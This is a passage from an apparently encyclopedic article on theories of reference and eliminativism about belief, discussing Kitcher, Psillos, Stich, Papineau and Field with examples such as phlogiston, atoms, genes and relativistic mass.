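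Kitcher illustrates this with a story in which Eustacia Evergreen, a millionairess tired of publicity, hires an impostor to live her public life. The impostor moves to a new town and makes friends with the neighbours. When one of them promises to introduce a guest to the famous Eustacia Evergreen, he refers to the millionairess. When another announces that Eustacia has invited them to go skiing, he refers to the impostor. The neighbours all use the same name and don't know that there are two women.

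Kitcher later distinguished three ways in which a speaker's use of a word can get its reference, which he calls modes of reference. Bishop and Stich quote his account of them:

- In the descriptive mode, the speaker mainly intends to pick out whatever fits a certain description.
- In the baptismal mode, the speaker mainly intends to pick out a particular thing that is present, or a set of things of which one is present.
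- In the conformist mode, the speaker intends to use the word as other people do, or as she herself did before. A causal chain then leads back to an earlier use in one of the other two modes.

Kitcher's main example is the English chemist Joseph Priestley. In 1774 Priestley used focused sunlight to heat the red calx of mercury, which turned into mercury and gave off a gas. In modern terms, mercury oxide had broken down into mercury and oxygen. But Priestley believed that a calx had to absorb phlogiston to become a metal, so he concluded that this calx had taken phlogiston out of the air, and he called the remaining gas "dephlogisticated air". This also seemed to explain why things burned so well in the gas, since air without phlogiston could absorb more of it. After finding that mice did well in the gas, Priestley breathed it himself and reported that his chest felt "peculiarly light and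 easy" for some time afterwards.

What was Priestley talking about? If "dephlogisticated air" always means air from which someone has removed the phlogiston, he was talking about nothing, because there is no phlogiston to remove. But the mice were certainly breathing something. Kitcher's answer is that it depends on the occasion. When Priestley argued that the gas left over after heating the calx must be dephlogisticated air, he was using the descriptive mode, and the words referred to nothing. When he described how the mice behaved, he was using the baptismal mode, and the words referred to oxygen. So Priestley could report true discoveries in the vocabulary of a false theory. (Bishop and Stich question whether Kitcher is entitled to call these reports true.)

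Kitcher decides between the modes by asking which referent would best explain why the speaker said what he did, assuming that the speaker's thoughts relate to one another and to the world much as ours do. Priestley's report on the mice would be hard to explain if he was not talking about the gas they were breathing.

According to Kitcher, "phlogiston" itself sometimes referred to something. In the early 1780s Priestley and another chemist, Richard Kirwan, came to think that phlogiston was the "inflammable air" that acids release from metals, which is hydrogen. Priestley then described some of this gas's properties under the name "phlogiston", and Kitcher takes those statements to be about hydrogen.

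The shifts did not cause much confusion at the time. Phlogiston chemists believed that the gas from the red calx *was* air without phlogiston, so they did not need to distinguish the two uses. Lavoisier rejected that belief, but Priestley had stated it openly, so Lavoisier could tell what Priestley was talking about. Kitcher calls all the ways a community fixes a word's reference its "reference potential". This helps explain how a concept can change completely without a sudden break. A community first adds a new way of fixing the reference and later drops the old one.

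But Priestley saw no difference between the two uses, and this is also a difficulty for Kitcher. Priestley thought air is good to breathe when it can take up a lot of phlogiston from the lungs. Suppose he had said that the mice were thriving because dephlogisticated air had room for their phlogiston. He would have been talking about the gas in the vessel and also relying on the description, and he would have had no reason to give one intention priority over the other. Kitcher allows that in some cases two hypotheses about reference explain a speaker's words equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is right.

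Kitcher does not apply the theory to beliefs, but it could be extended to them. Someone who explains that Anna is at the peephole because of what she believes may be referring to whatever inner state sent her there, even if folk psychology is mostly wrong about that state. A philosopher who says that beliefs are separate inner states with meanings may be using the descriptive mode, and may be referring to nothing. An eliminativist who says there are no beliefs and a follower of Lycan who says there are could then both be right, because they would be using "belief" differently. *Ambiguous Reference* defends a similar view, that natural kind terms have a causal-historical reading in some conversations and a descriptive reading in others.

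### Later refinements

Pointing at a sample does not settle which kind a speaker is naming, so the baptismal mode needs further explanation. In 2000, Kyle Stanford and Kitcher proposed that whoever introduces a natural kind term notices that certain samples share several properties, and guesses that some underlying feature is among the causes of all of them. For example, water boils, freezes and dissolves salt. These properties have partly different causes (air pressure affects boiling, for instance), but the structure of the water molecule is among the causes of each. "Water" therefore refers to whatever has that structure. If the guess is wrong, the term fails to refer in the intended way. On this account, Lycan would need a single underlying feature that is among the causes of everything people explain by belief, and psychologists might not find one.

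Stathis Psillos changed the theory in a different way, for terms that scientists introduce to explain an observed effect. *Causal Descriptivism and the Reference of Theoretical Terms*, by Psillos (2012), defends the result as an alternative to both of the standard theories. Hao gives the condition as follows:

R(x) = x causes phenomena φ, and D(x)

Term t refers to x if and only if R(x).

Here φ is the effect to be explained, and D(x) is a description of how x supposedly causes it. In the case of phlogiston, φ is burning and D(x) is the claim that the burning body contains x and releases it. Oxygen helps to cause burning, but it comes from the air and combines with the burning body. It therefore meets only the causal half of the condition, and "phlogiston" does not refer to it.

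In 1999 Psillos also required the description to capture the properties that make something a member of its kind. By 2012 he had dropped this requirement and accepted any properties that are enough to identify the thing. This makes it easier for early scientists to count as referring to things whose nature they did not yet understand.

It remains unclear how much the description should include. If D(x) is too detailed, nothing will fit it, and if it is too thin, "phlogiston" will refer to oxygen again. Psillos trusts scientists to find a balance in practice. Hao is less confident, because early physicists thought that an electron had a definite position and momentum at all times, which is false according to quantum mechanics. Hao therefore builds the experimental conditions into the description. Early physicists knew how to make a cloud chamber, a container of vapour in which charged particles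 leave visible tracks. At the level of detail that a cloud chamber can show, electrons do behave as though they had a definite position and momentum. This description is still true, and a physicist today could follow the old instructions and detect electrons. The change does not make "phlogiston" refer, because there are no conditions under which all burning things give off a single substance that makes them burn.

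Hao's remedy seems hard to apply to "belief", because people introduced that word without using any apparatus. Whether beliefs exist would again depend on whether D(x) requires a separate state for each belief. Psillos's theory rules out oxygen as the referent of "phlogiston" more convincingly than Lycan's does, but eliminativists and their opponents would still have the same disagreement as under the description theory.

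The table below gives the verdicts of the main theories, assuming that folk psychology is largely false. The mixed theories' verdicts on "belief" are extrapolations.

| Theory | "Phlogiston" | "Dephlogisticated air" | "Belief" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive description: the referent must fit all or almost all of the theory | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Weighted description: the referent must fit the more important claims well enough | Nothing on most weightings; perhaps electrons if the threshold is low | Oxygen if its effects on flames and breathing count for most; nothing if the absence of phlogiston does | Depends on the weight given to features such as separateness |
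| Causal-historical: the referent is whatever people first attached the word to | Oxygen or de-oxygenated gas if they attached it to something involved in burning; nothing if they introduced it by description | Oxygen if the chain leads back to Priestley's samples; nothing if it leads back to the definition of phlogiston | An information-bearing inner state, on Lycan's view; nothing if people introduced the word by a description that nothing fits |
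| Mixed, Kitcher's version: the referent depends on the occasion | Usually nothing; sometimes hydrogen | Oxygen on some occasions, nothing on others | An inner state on some occasions, nothing on others |
| Mixed, Psillos's version with Hao's changes: the referent must cause the effect in the way described | Nothing | Oxygen when Priestley was reporting his experiments; nothing before he had isolated the gas | Depends on how much the causal description includes |

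## Stich's argument that there may be no fact of the matter

If the verdict on beliefs depends on which theory of reference is correct, we need to know which one is. In 1991 Stich could not settle the prior question of what would make any theory of reference correct. This led him to two arguments against worrying about eliminativism. The first is that if folk psychology is as bad as eliminativists think, "There are no beliefs" is neither true nor false. The second is that even if that sentence is true, it is of no interest. He admitted that this might seem a bit wild to readers, as it did to him.

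### A theory with gaps

Philosophers mostly test theories of reference against people's judgements about particular cases, as Kripke did with the story of Gödel and Schmidt. Stich thinks the most plausible reason these judgements matter is that they come from a tacit theory of reference, which people use without being able to state it, much as they use the rules of grammar. On this view, a philosopher's theory of reference is a psychological theory, and it is correct if it accurately describes the tacit one. The tacit theory works well enough for everyday conversation, but there is no reason to expect it to cover every case a philosopher can invent, and Stich thinks it often doesn't cover cases that don't arise naturally.

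His first argument can be set out as follows:

1. A theory of reference is correct if it accurately describes the tacit theory behind people's judgements about reference.
2. That tacit theory has little or nothing to say about the terms of a badly mistaken theory.
3. So if folk psychology is badly mistaken, nothing settles whether "believes that p" is true of anyone.
4. Eliminativism is the claim that "believes that p" is true of no one.
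5. So if folk psychology is badly mistaken, eliminativism is neither true nor false.

On this argument, eliminativism is false if folk psychology is roughly right, since there are then beliefs, and has no truth value if folk psychology is badly wrong. Eliminativists spend most of their time collecting evidence against folk psychology, but such evidence could never show that eliminativism is true.

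Stich supports the second premise with a test that readers can try on themselves. The reader picks a theory they accept and one of its central terms, then imagines learning that one tenet is false and that something quite different is true instead, then that the same goes for another tenet, and so on. After each step, the reader asks whether the term, as used in the old theory, referred to anything. With "virus", for example, the reader might imagine learning that viruses contain no genetic material, then that they never enter cells, then that they are a by-product of illness and do not cause it, and finally that they are several unrelated kinds of debris. Most people would probably say after the first step that viruses exist and that biologists were wrong about them, but by the last step it is hard to know what to say. Stich reports that most people who try the test often lose any clear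 intuitions once the theory is badly wrong. He acknowledges that the premise is empirical and that a persuasive defence of it would take more data than he had.

### How good is the evidence?

Stich later tried to collect people's judgments about what scientists' terms refer to. Cohnitz (2007), in *What is Wrong with Arguments from Reference?*, describes a pilot study that Stich reported in his 1996 book *Deconstructing the Mind*. Participants read what Democritus said about atoms, or what Mendel said about genes, alongside the modern scientific account, and judged whether Democritus or Mendel was referring to the same things as modern scientists. Some other cases were fictional. Stich dropped the project after a preliminary look at about a hundred responses, because people agreed so little that he could find no shared principles behind their answers.

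These results do not quite support the premise. Stich's first argument needs people who have no answer, and disagreement is not evidence that they have none. Someone who is sure that Mendel was talking about genes and someone who is sure that he wasn't may both have tacit theories that cover the case, but different ones. "There are no beliefs" might then be true when one of them says it and false when the other does, much as a sentence can be grammatical in one dialect and not in another.

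"Phlogiston" is a bigger problem for the premise. The word clearly belongs to a badly mistaken theory, so if the premise is right, there should be no fact about whether phlogiston exists. But most people who know the story say firmly that it doesn't. Stich himself explains eliminativism as the view that there are no beliefs, just as there are no witches, phlogiston or caloric. If these are clear cases, people's tacit theory does have answers for at least some badly mistaken theories. Stich can reply that it *often* has none, which is mostly how he words the claim. But then he has to show that "belief" is one of the unclear cases.

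His test does not show this, because it works by small steps. If you pluck the hairs from a man's head one at a time, at some point nobody can say whether he is bald, but it is still a fact that a man with no hair at all is bald. Similarly, answers about "virus" could be unclear halfway through the test and clear again at the end of a longer one.

The first premise is also doubtful, since there may be no stable tacit theory to describe. Stich mentioned this worry in 1991 and set it aside. His 1992 paper *What Is a Theory of Mental Representation?* discusses the psychology of concepts at some length. Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues had proposed that people classify things by comparing them with a typical example, so that an emu counts as a bird although it neither flies nor sings. Other psychologists suggested that people sometimes construct a concept on the spot to suit the occasion. According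 to Stich, no everyday concept that psychologists had studied had a strict definition. He was writing about the concept of mental content, but he thought much of what he said applied to reference too. If so, people may judge whether a word refers by asking how closely it resembles clear cases such as "cat". The words of failed theories would resemble them in some ways and not in others, and the answer might depend on how the question was worded. This would make Stich's conclusion more plausible, though it would no longer rest on a gap in an otherwise settled theory.

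Calvo Garzon (1999), in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, replies to both of Stich's arguments. Against the first, he grants for the sake of argument that people have no clear intuitions about "belief", and argues that eliminativism is still true or false because of the logic of sentences about belief. If "Tom's belief that the cat is on the mat" worked like the name "Santa Claus", and there were no such belief, sentences containing it might be neither true nor false. But on Calvo Garzon's analysis, "Tom believes that the cat is on the mat" means roughly

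∃y (Tom believes y & y has the same content as "the cat is on the mat")

that is, there is something which Tom believes and which has that content. If there are no beliefs, nothing can take the place of y, so the sentence is simply false. General laws of folk psychology, such as "Anyone who believes that p and q believes that p", would be true, but only because they would never apply to anyone. An eliminativist can live with that.

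This is a good account of what follows if "believes" is true of nobody, but Stich claimed that there is no fact about whether it is true of anybody. Suppose again that Clouseau's memory works like Network A. If it is unclear whether he then believes that the hotel is closed, it is equally unclear whether there is a y that he believes and that has that content, so the logical analysis does not remove the uncertainty.

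### What would make a theory of reference right?

The first argument has another gap. Even if people's tacit theory gives no answer about "belief", there may still be one, depending on what kind of thing the tacit theory is. Stich took up this question in *Deconstructing the Mind* and returned to it in 2009 in *Replies to Critics*. There he calls the tacit theory "folk semantics" and compares it with two other tacit theories. The two comparisons suggest opposite conclusions.

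One possibility is that folk semantics is like a grammar. On the view that Noam Chomsky made standard, a sentence is grammatical in a dialect because the grammar in its speakers' heads counts it as grammatical. That grammar cannot be wrong, although a linguist can describe it wrongly. Stich compares this with Stich-chess, a game he invents in which a capture that leaves your opponent with only three pieces also counts as checkmate. Nobody could discover that such a capture is not really checkmate in Stich-chess, because the rule is part of what defines checkmate in that game. If folk semantics is like this, a word refers to a thing just because folk semantics implies that it does.

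The other comparison is with folk physics, the tacit theory people rely on when they throw and catch things. Psychologists have found that it is closer to the medieval theory of impetus than to Newton's physics. On the impetus theory, a thrown object carries a force that gradually runs out. So folk physics is partly false, and physicists are the people to ask about how objects move. If folk semantics is like folk physics, it could be wrong about reference, and some science would have to correct it.

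The first argument needs reference to resemble grammar rather than physics, although in 1991 Stich mentioned the two together as though it made no difference which one reference resembled. There is no fact about what the rules of a game require in a situation they don't cover, but when folk physics doesn't cover a situation, such as a clock moving at nearly the speed of light, there is still a fact about what happens, even though people don't know it by intuition. A gap in folk semantics would therefore leave no fact about what "belief" refers to only if folk semantics determines what words refer to.

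Calvo Garzon suggests that defenders of a scientific theory of reference would object that the relevant evidence is whatever the best such theory needs, and that ordinary people's intuitions matter only indirectly, if at all. Stich calls this second approach proto-science. His 1992 paper illustrates the difference with disease. Anthropologists can describe how people in various cultures think about disease, but finding out what disease *is* requires studying medicine. Perhaps some science can likewise establish what reference is, whatever people think about it.

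No science studies reference the way medicine studies disease. The best anyone can do is look for sciences whose explanations use a relation between words and things, and then work out what that relation must be like for the explanations to succeed. Robert Cummins had done this for mental representation in one branch of cognitive science, but he thought it naive to assume that different branches share one notion of representation. Linguistics, psychology, anthropology and history might all use something like reference, and Stich thinks they could well use different notions of it.

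Priestley's "dephlogisticated air" shows how this might happen. A historian explaining why other chemists could repeat his experiments has good reason to connect the phrase with oxygen, since that is what they all collected. A psychologist explaining how Priestley reasoned may care more about the description he had in mind, which nothing fits. Both relations could be scientifically respectable. An eliminativist asking whether "belief" refers could then face what Stich calls an embarrassment of riches, where the word refers on one science's account but not on another's, and no further science can decide between them.

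How likely is it? In 1996 Stich doubted that any of these fields made real explanatory use of a relation like reference. By 2009 the philosopher Michael Devitt had persuaded him that, at least for linguistics, the matter was more complex than he had allowed. So the embarrassment of riches is still only a possibility. (Devitt and Frank Jackson have each proposed a way to pick out one relation as the right one.)

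In the 1992 paper, Stich reached a slightly different conclusion than he had in 1991. He thought there would be several correct accounts of reference, some describing everyday notions and others describing notions useful in particular sciences. Eliminativism would probably be true on some of these accounts and false on others. Asking whether it is true without specifying an account would be like asking whether a town is to the left without saying of what.

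Stich thought this applied even to the weaker claim that beliefs will play no part in a mature science of the mind. Cummins had argued that computational psychology classifies mental states without regard to a person's surroundings, whereas common-sense psychology classifies beliefs partly by those surroundings. He seems to have concluded that beliefs are not among the states that computational psychologists study. Stich, who had used similar arguments, objected that this shows only that the two theories are incompatible. Both could still be about the same states, with common-sense psychology wrong about them. If every such conflict meant that the theories were about different things, theorists could hardly ever disagree.

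Some eliminativists could accept all this. Stich treats eliminativism as a thesis about what exists, but Tümkaya (2026) argues in *Method Before Ontology* that its founders, among whom he counts Stich, meant it mainly as a thesis about method. It concerned how to revise, replace or retire psychological concepts under pressure from science, and any conclusions about what exists came second. Someone with this view can advise psychologists to stop classifying states as beliefs without claiming that "There are no beliefs" is true.

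### REFERENCE*

In his second argument, Stich supposes that folk semantics does settle the question about "belief", and in the way eliminativists want. He also assumes that some causal-historical theory describes folk semantics best. He then points out that the causal chains from his use of "Rebecca" to his daughter, from "water" to water, and from "quark" to quarks are very different from one another. He calls the chains that people accept as connecting words with things a "mixed bag", and thinks they have nothing important in common except that people count them all as reference.

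In outline, the argument goes like this:

1. Ordinary reference is a mixed collection of relations between words and things, held together only by people's intuitions.
2. There are therefore many other collections that are no more mixed than this one. Stich calls them REFERENCE*, REFERENCE** and so on. Each connects at least some words with different things.
3. Even if "believes that p" refers to nothing, it REFERS* to plenty of people on some of these alternatives.
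4. The only thing that distinguishes reference from the alternatives is that intuition happens to favour it.
5. That is no reason to care about reference more than about REFERENCE*.
6. So even if "believes that p" refers to nothing, this is of no great interest.

*Deconstructing the Mind* adds that our intuitive preference for reference over its alternatives is largely a historical accident, like many details of English grammar. It also defines a version of eliminativism for each alternative. ELIMINATIVISM*, for example, is true if and only if "is a belief" REFERS* to nothing. Stich thought some of these versions were bound to be true and others false.

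Calvo Garzon asks why they are "bound to" be, since Stich never describes a mapping on which "belief" refers to something even though it refers to nothing on the ordinary mapping. He tries to construct one himself and fails. His first attempt uses W. V. Quine's reinterpretations, on which "rabbit" might be true of brief stages or attached parts of rabbits. But taking "belief" to be true of stages of beliefs would still leave its extension empty, because if there are no beliefs, there are no stages of them.

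His second attempt uses an idea of Putnam's. Take a permutation π that exchanges every object in the world for some other object, and let each predicate F be true of the replacements for the things it used to be true of:

new extension of F = {π(x) : x is F}

Calvo Garzon objects that this would cut the causal links between words and things. Nobody could use such a mapping to predict what people will say or to learn about the world from what they tell us. The permutation fails even without this objection, because if nothing is F, there is nothing to replace and the new extension is empty too.

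Calvo Garzon calls the result a stand-off, since he has not shown that no suitable mapping exists and Stich has not produced one. But Lycan had in effect already produced one. Suppose the description theory is the correct account of ordinary reference, and nothing fits the description of beliefs. Lycan's causal relation is then one of the alternatives, and it makes "belief" pick out inner states that carry information. Those states help to cause what people say and do, so the mapping keeps the causal links that Calvo Garzon requires. He also asks what "phlogiston" could refer to on some other mapping, and finds no answer that fits modern physics. Chemists and philosophers have suggested several candidates, including oxygen, electrons and chemical potential.

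Stich has good grounds for saying that there are alternatives to ordinary reference, but intuition may not be the only reason to prefer ordinary reference. Coins, banknotes and bank balances also differ physically, yet they all do the same job. The various causal chains might also share a job, such as letting people use one another's words as a source of information. If someone tells you there is water in the jug, you can use that information to get a drink if you connect "water" with water, but not if you connect it with gravel. This usefulness is a reason to prefer ordinary reference to many of the alternatives, and it doesn't depend on intuition.

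However, practical success gives little reason to prefer one mapping to others very similar to it. The description theory and the causal-historical theory agree about the water in the jug. They disagree mainly about unusual cases, including the words of failed theories, where practical success hardly ever depends on which mapping people use. Stich's fourth premise is false as a general claim, but it may be true of the mappings that matter for eliminativism.

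If it is, the stakes in the debate look much smaller. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had written that the collapse of folk psychology would be the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species. Stich replied in 1992 that surely nobody thinks eliminativism would be a catastrophe on every theory of reference. Anyone who thought it would be one on a particular theory would have to explain why, and Stich had no idea how that explanation would go. He still thought it worth finding out how the mind works and how much of folk psychology is false. But he wrote in 1991 that going on to ask whether its terms really refer was "at best a quixotic enterprise".

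### Venus and the big bang

Cohnitz suggests reading the two arguments as a dilemma. If folk semantics doesn't settle whether "is a belief" applies to anything, there is no fact about whether beliefs exist. If it does, the fact depends on a historical accident and is of no interest. Either way, the debate about eliminativism is pointless.

Nothing in the dilemma seems to depend on beliefs in particular. Cohnitz says that John Searle and Christopher Gauker persuaded Stich that something must have gone wrong, because the same reasoning would make every dispute about what exists pointless. It would apply to black holes, for example, and whether they exist is plainly an important question in physics. Jackson (2009) warns in *Eliminativism and the Theory of Reference* that if the argument works for beliefs, it also works for Venus, the big bang and cures for AIDS. Stich says that Jackson had helped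 to convince him of this years earlier.

The objection is fatal to the second argument as it stands. There are mappings on which "black hole" picks out teacups, and others on which it picks out nothing. If the existence of such mappings made it uninteresting whether there are beliefs, it would also make it uninteresting whether there are black holes. Cohnitz points out that this absurd result does not show where the argument goes wrong. One likely mistake is the assumption that whatever depends on a historical accident is uninteresting. It is an accident that English speakers use "black hole" for certain objects in space and not for teacups. That accident determines what people are asking when they say "Are there black holes?", but it does not affect what exists in space or make the answer uninteresting.

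Cohnitz thinks the objection also works against the first half of the dilemma, but it is less decisive there. The first argument concerns the terms of badly mistaken theories, and astronomers are not badly mistaken about Venus. Allowing several correct accounts of reference also causes little trouble in this case. The planet fits nearly everything astronomers say about it and is what people first attached the name to, so description theories and causal-historical theories both imply that "Venus" refers. A defender of Stich could therefore say that "Venus exists" is true on every reasonable account of reference, whereas "Beliefs exist" is true on some and false on others.

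This solves only part of the problem. Suppose physicists had found that their theory of black holes was badly wrong and wanted to know whether there are any black holes at all. If the first argument is sound, they could never have concluded that there are none, because once the theory was bad enough the question would have had no answer. Turning to proto-science would not have helped them much, since they would have had to wait for linguists to finish a theory of reference before they could say whether black holes exist. If linguists and psychologists then produced different theories, the physicists would have had conflicting answers.

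Stich came to think that no result in linguistics could settle such a question. He gave up both arguments because he no longer accepted that questions about existence depend on a theory of reference, a point he later developed in Bishop and Stich. There may still be no fact about whether beliefs exist, for a reason unrelated to Venus. Papineau agrees with Stich that the question may have no definite answer, but he thinks this is because the definition of "belief" is imprecise.

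## When an imprecise definition leaves reference open

Nobody has a complete definition of "belief", or of most other theoretical terms. This is awkward for description theories, because nothing seems to settle which of a theory's claims belong in a term's definition. Quine argued that there is often no fact about whether a claim helps define a word or just describes what the word refers to. If so, people who talk about atoms, genes or beliefs might not be saying anything definite. Papineau agrees with Quine that most theoretical definitions are imprecise, but argues that the imprecision is usually harmless. Certain discoveries can make it harmful, and the discovery that human memory works like Network A might be one of them.

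### Certain and doubtful assumptions

Papineau sorts the assumptions that people accept about a term's referent into three groups:

- Y ("yes"): assumptions that certainly help to define the term.
- P ("perhaps"): assumptions that may or may not help to define it, because nothing in people's use of the term settles the matter.
- N ("no"): assumptions that people believe but that certainly do not help to define it.

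If an assumption in N turns out to be false, people were wrong about the thing, but the word still refers to it. The other two groups can cause trouble in two ways. A definition that contains too little will fit several things, and one that contains too much will fit nothing. The term has a determinate referent, despite the imprecision, if it meets two conditions:

1. Exactly one thing satisfies Y.
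2. That same thing satisfies Y and P together.

In symbols,

∃x (P(x) & ∀z (Y(z) ↔ z = x))

This is enough because every way of making the definition precise gives the term the same referent, so nobody needs to choose between them. Making the definition precise means adding some of the doubtful assumptions in P to the certain ones in Y. Only one thing satisfies Y, and it also satisfies everything in P, so it alone fits the new definition, whichever assumptions are added.

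The imprecision in the definition of "atom" is harmless. The three assumptions that defined it earlier, about chemical separation, elements and whole-number ratios, can go in Y. Everyone now believes that atoms have nuclei, but it is unclear whether this is part of what "atom" means, so it goes in P. Only one kind of thing satisfies the assumptions in Y, and things of that kind have nuclei. Chemists therefore refer to the same things whether or not they count having a nucleus as part of the definition.

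The imprecision does leave one question about atoms open. If another possible world had particles that behaved chemically just as atoms do but were the same all the way through, would they be atoms? Papineau thinks that nothing decides this, and that it does not matter. It matters greatly to science that atoms have nuclei, but not that they would have them in every possible world.

Sorting assumptions into three groups is a simplification, since the borders between the groups are probably vague too. In Papineau's scoring version of the definition, the vagueness of a "reasonably high" score is similarly harmless if one candidate passes even on a strict reading and no other passes even on a loose one. Habashi's electrons passed a threshold of one half but not one of 80%, so if both are reasonable readings of the definition, the imprecision of "phlogiston" is not harmless.

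### When the doubtful assumptions rule everything out

For a long time, people assumed that the shortest path between two points would obey Euclid's geometry, in which the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. They had no reason to ask whether this was part of what "straight line" meant. According to general relativity, however, shortest paths near a massive body do not quite obey Euclid's geometry. They satisfy the assumption that is definitely part of the meaning, that a straight line is the shortest distance between two points, but nothing in physical space satisfies both that assumption and the Euclidean one. So it is indeterminate whether there are any straight lines.

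When a definition is too imprecise to settle what a term refers to, Papineau recommends tightening it. For "straight line", we can either add the Euclidean assumption to the definition, which makes "There are no straight lines in physical space" true, or leave it out, which makes "There are straight lines, but they are not Euclidean" true. He doubts that either choice is more correct.

"Belief" could turn out to be a similar case. Suppose people are certain that beliefs carry information and combine with desires to produce actions, but unsure whether a belief must also have its own causal structure inside the head, which connectionist models seem to leave out. If memory works like Network A, Clouseau has states that satisfy the first two assumptions but none that also satisfy the third, so nothing settles whether "belief" refers to them. Papineau concludes only that the existence of beliefs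 would be indeterminate if the connectionists were right about memory, which he does not think they are.

This is more limited than Stich's 1991 conclusion that eliminativism has no truth value if folk psychology is badly mistaken. On Papineau's model, whether it has one depends on which parts of folk psychology are mistaken. If psychologists found that beliefs have a causal structure of their own, "belief" would refer to them. If they found that nothing in people's heads both carries information and helps to produce action, even the assumptions that definitely belong to the definition would fail, and there would be no beliefs. Similarly, physicists who discovered that their theory of black holes was badly wrong could conclude that there are none if nothing satisfied even the definite part of the definition.

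An eliminativist could reply that separateness belongs in Y. Ramsey and colleagues seem to treat it that way, whereas Clark is willing to drop it. Papineau regards such disputes as empirical questions about how a community uses a word. In the method he describes, a researcher asks people what they would say if no single thing satisfied a given set of assumptions. If the set is Y, they should answer that there are no Fs. If it is Y and P together, they should answer that they are not sure. If the set fails only when N is added, they should answer that there are Fs and that people were wrong about them.

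People who say they would keep the word might be planning to change its meaning. Papineau admits this, but thinks we would need extra evidence for it, such as an announcement that they meant to use the word differently. A harder problem is that a community may disagree about the definition. If half of it puts separateness in Y and the other half puts it in N, nobody's definition is imprecise on this point, but people mean different things by "belief". This makes no difference if beliefs are in fact separate, because everyone then refers to the same states. If they are not separate, the two halves will give different answers to "Are there beliefs?", and each answer will be correct for the people who give it.

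### When several things fit

A discovery can also show that the assumptions that definitely belong to a definition fit more than one thing. Papineau gives the example of the gene, because molecular biologists have found that various kinds of stretches of DNA satisfy the undisputed criteria. In the 1950s, for example, the American biologist Seymour Benzer studied a virus that infects bacteria and found that three units of heredity that geneticists had tended to assume were the same differ in size: the unit that does a particular job in the organism, the smallest unit that can mutate, and the smallest unit that chromosomes can exchange. If the undisputed part of the definition says only that a gene is a piece of hereditary material that affects an organism's traits, it fits all three. Adding the assumption about function picks out a fairly long stretch of DNA, while adding the one about mutation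 picks out a much shorter one. Kitcher describes Benzer's contribution as a refinement of the concept.

"Mass" is Papineau's other example. Newtonian physicists thought of a body's mass as the amount of matter in it. In Einstein's special theory of relativity, two quantities have a claim to the name. Rest mass, m, stays the same however fast a body moves. Relativistic mass, M, is the body's momentum divided by its velocity, and it increases with speed v:

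M = m / √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. For an airliner at 250 metres per second, the two differ by less than one part in a trillion, so it is not surprising that nobody had noticed. At 60% of the speed of light, M is 25% larger than m. Newtonian physicists had no reason to prefer one to the other, because they did not know that there were two.

Newtonian physicists could say which of two cannonballs had more mass. It would therefore be absurd to conclude that they never said anything true about mass just because two things fit a definition of "mass" that requires exactly one.

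### Partial reference

To solve this problem, the philosopher Hartry Field proposed in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that "mass", as Newtonians used it, partially referred to each of the two quantities and determinately referred to neither.

Field uses an older example in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*. Before Newton, people did not distinguish mass from weight. They applied "heavier than" almost entirely to things at the Earth's surface, where the more massive of two objects nearly always weighs more. Some of what they said may favour reading the term as "more massive than" and some as "weighs more than", but Field thinks the two readings are about equally matched. He also denies that the term referred to nothing, because then no one would ever have said anything true by calling one thing heavier than another, which he finds "hard to swallow".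 He concludes that "heavier than" "sort of stood for" both relations.

Suppose a 12-kilogram rock is on the Moon, where it weighs about 19 newtons, and a 5-kilogram rock is on the Earth, where it weighs about 49. The rock on the Moon has more mass but less weight than the rock on the Earth. On the pre-Newtonian use of "heavier than", there is no fact about which rock is heavier. But a 20-kilogram rock on the Earth, which weighs about 196 newtons, has more mass and more weight than either, so it is determinately heavier than both.

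The general rule is that a sentence is determinately true if it is true whichever candidate the term refers to, and determinately false if it is false whichever candidate the term refers to. Otherwise there is no fact about whether it is true. Applied to "mass", the rule gives these results:

| Sentence | If "mass" means rest mass | If "mass" means relativistic mass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| This anvil has more mass than that feather (both at rest) | True | True | True |
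| A body's mass is the same at every speed | True | False | Indeterminate |
| A body's momentum is its mass times its velocity | False | True | Indeterminate |
| A body's mass is the same at every speed, and its momentum is its mass times its velocity | False | False | False |

Newtonian physicists believed both halves of the last row. Their theory was false, even though neither half is determinately false on its own. They still knew that anvils have more mass than feathers. Schurz (2011), in *Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth*, gives a more general reason to expect old theories to have got a good deal right. If a newer theory succeeds in the same domain as an older one, under certain conditions the expressions responsible for the older theory's success correspond, within that domain, to expressions in the newer one. His examples are phlogiston and mass.

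Physicists can also remove the indeterminacy by tightening the definition, and many now use "mass" only for rest mass, though some still defend relativistic mass. According to Petkov's *On Relativistic Mass*, Einstein defined two relativistic masses in 1905, one for acceleration along the direction of motion and one for acceleration across it, but later avoided the concept.

Partial reference also shows that a word can be useful even when its definition fits two things and nobody can make it more precise. In an example Field borrows from the philosopher Robert Brandom, some English speakers lose contact with everyone else before the invention of complex numbers, and later invent them independently. They call the two square roots of −1 "/" and "\", where we call them "i" and "−i". Nothing could settle which of their symbols means i, because exchanging i and −i throughout any mathematical sentence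 leaves its truth value unchanged. For the same reason, it makes no difference to their mathematics. "The square of / is −1", for example, is true on either interpretation. So Papineau's condition is sufficient for imprecision to be harmless, but not necessary.

The philosopher Steve Leeds accepted that terms in past theories could be indeterminate but denied that our own could be. This would matter for "belief", since we still use the word. If all we mean by "refers" is that "belief" refers to beliefs, "mass" to mass and so on, it is hard to see how our own words could lack definite referents. Field answers that "refers" can be indeterminate too, and that its interpretation varies with those of the other words. Any acceptable interpretation on which "i" stands for one of the two square roots of −1 is also one on which "refers" connects "i" with that root. "'i' refers to i" is then true on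 every acceptable interpretation, although nothing settles which root it is. Field adds that physicists already expect to replace some of the quantities in Einstein's theory of gravitation, so they have good reason to suspect that their words for those quantities are indeterminate.

### Is there a hidden fact?

Some philosophers would say that "heavier than" always referred to mass or always referred to weight, and that we can never find out which. Timothy Williamson holds this kind of view about vague words such as "rich". The argument is that either Joe is rich or he is not. If he is, it is a fact that he is, and if he is not, it is a fact that he is not. So there is a fact about whether Joe is rich, even if he is a borderline case and we know everything about his finances.

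Field finds this "beyond belief". He thinks it confuses questions whose answers we cannot discover with questions that have no answer. Our theories may imply that nobody can learn certain details of a black hole's interior, but there can still be facts about them. Lorentz and Einstein agreed that no experiment could show whether two distant events were absolutely simultaneous, but disagreed about whether there was a fact to be found. One can resist the argument by applying the rule for partial reference. "The rock on the Moon is heavier or it is not" is true on both interpretations of "heavier", but neither half is true on both. The argument's first premise can therefore be true even if there is no fact about which half is right.

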